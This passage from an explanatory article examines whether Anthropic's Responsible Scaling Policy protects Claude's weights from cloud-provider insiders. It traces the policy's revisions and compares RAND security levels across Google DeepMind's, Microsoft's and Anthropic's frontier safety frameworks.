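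Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also fits them, since it expected that its model wouldn't meaningfully increase these groups' ability to do harm. The wording allows this reading, though it would be odd for a promise to resist corporate espionage to exclude the companies best placed to commit it.

Under the policy, Anthropic would also resolve unintentionally ambiguous wording by following the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy. It would then try to clarify the wording in the next update. Outsiders could show that an interpretation was strained, but they could not overrule it.

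Habryka made a good case that the policy was misleading about cloud providers. His stronger claim, that Anthropic was probably in violation, is harder to support. It holds only if "insider" has its narrow meaning, the limit on the ten groups is strict, and the espionage team would succeed inside buildings that neither he nor the public can inspect. The 2025 attacks on protected memory make that success more plausible, but they don't show what would happen on the servers running Claude.

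### The policy after version 3.0

Habryka preferred that Anthropic fix the policy by explicitly excluding the major cloud providers. Failing that, he suggested using a word other than "insider", or at least defining the term clearly. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version.

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was a complete rewrite that took effect on February 24. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the most significant update to the policy so far. They explain that under the old version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

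Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not list any attackers that the company promises to stop or define an insider. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about risk and the kinds of people that argument should address.

This removes the contradiction Habryka complained about but doesn't answer his question. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so they shouldn't get weaker. But a reader can no longer compare them with a list of attackers and check whether a Google technician is on it.

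RAND's levels now appear in a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The recommendations include security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams in fields such as AI.

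Anthropic's own plans for the second kind of model are less specific about security and don't commit it to reaching SL4. The company promises to complete ambitious research projects on resisting the best-resourced attackers and to monitor all its important AI development for threats, including insiders.

For these research models, Anthropic also recommends protection against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access". The measures it describes would restrict Anthropic's employees and contractors, up to the chief executive. "Other insiders" could include administrators at a cloud provider such as Amazon, but the policy doesn't mention them, and these restrictions wouldn't stop them.

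Another passage comes closer to Habryka's scenario. If a credible safety regime covered the whole industry, companies under it wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, could then host Claude without counting as possible thieves. The passage recommends that, until such a regime exists, companies defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside it, who could include a rival that owns the data centre.

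The new policy may eventually make the factual premises easier to check. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its protections and how well they work. It is allowed to remove sensitive details from the public version, including details about organisations it works with, so the parts about cloud providers may well be removed. An outside reviewer would see almost everything, but a full outside review is compulsory in only two cases. One is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, asks for a review.

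### How other developers use the levels

Anthropic's policy was unusually detailed for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

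The assessment measured what companies had written down and didn't test whether they did it, so a high score doesn't show that Anthropic was right about its cloud providers. Anthropic's detailed list of attackers may also have made it easier to criticize, because critics can only accuse a company of breaking commitments it has made. The researchers found that vague commitments across the industry made it difficult to tell whether companies had kept them.

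That vagueness can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. But the researchers noted that it was still unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic says it handles the legal requirements in separate documents, so breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy wouldn't necessarily breach the framework that California enforces.

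Google DeepMind uses RAND's numbered levels more directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework ties security recommendations to particular capabilities and refers to the levels' goals and principles instead of their benchmarks. Microsoft's framework describes attackers much as RAND's SL3 does.

| Framework | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | SL2 |
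| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantially speeding up AI research | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Fully automating AI research teams | SL4 |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | "High" risk in a tracked area | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insider threats |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help for people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing ASL-3 protections |
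| Anthropic, July 2026 | New chemical or biological weapons, or automated research | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation for the industry |

Frameworks can set quite different security requirements for the same danger. For a model that helps with biological weapons, Google DeepMind's framework points to SL2, which by RAND's definition doesn't cover attacks by insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 covered at least insiders without access to the relevant systems. Google may protect such a model far better than SL2 requires, but SL2 alone doesn't oblige it to defend the weights against its own data centre staff.

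A developer that cites SL3 as its standard also adopts RAND's unclear definition of an insider. The definition matters more if the developer adopts RAND's goals rather than its benchmarks, because it then has no list of measures to show what it meant. If the developer rents its servers, it is unclear whether the cloud provider's administrators count as insiders. Google and Microsoft mostly avoid this problem because they own their clouds.

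### When the developer owns the cloud

Google built Gemini, so on either reading of "insider", SL3 should protect the model's weights from a Google employee who administers the servers running it. If the same employee also administers servers running Claude, Anthropic could classify them as an insider, a supplier's employee or a member of a rival's espionage team, even though their access to the two models might be identical.

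A developer that owns its cloud, as Google does, can apply RAND's SL3 measures against insiders to its data centre staff, host software and firmware, which a tenant cannot do. The rule against giving third parties access to the weights is also easier to follow, because the servers' owner is not a third party, although outside contractors still would be.

Some threats largely disappear when the cloud provider also developed the model. Google executives, for example, can't order the theft of a model the company already owns. A government order to the cloud provider would also reach the developer, which could challenge it.

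Individual employees remain a danger, and there may be many more possible insiders. An AI company that rents its servers might employ a few thousand people, while Google has well over 100,000, though most of them can't access the weights. An intruder who breaks into a cloud provider's identity system could also threaten the provider's own models if they depend on the same system as its customers' files.

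Owning the cloud doesn't make a developer's security easier for outsiders to verify either. Anthropic has a commercial reason to question what Amazon or Google tells it, and can take its business elsewhere. When one company builds the model, owns the servers and designs the chips, nobody outside it has that reason or that option. Attestation reports from Google's own chips may satisfy its security team if no single insider can forge them, but they give the public little independent evidence that Google has reached the security level it names.
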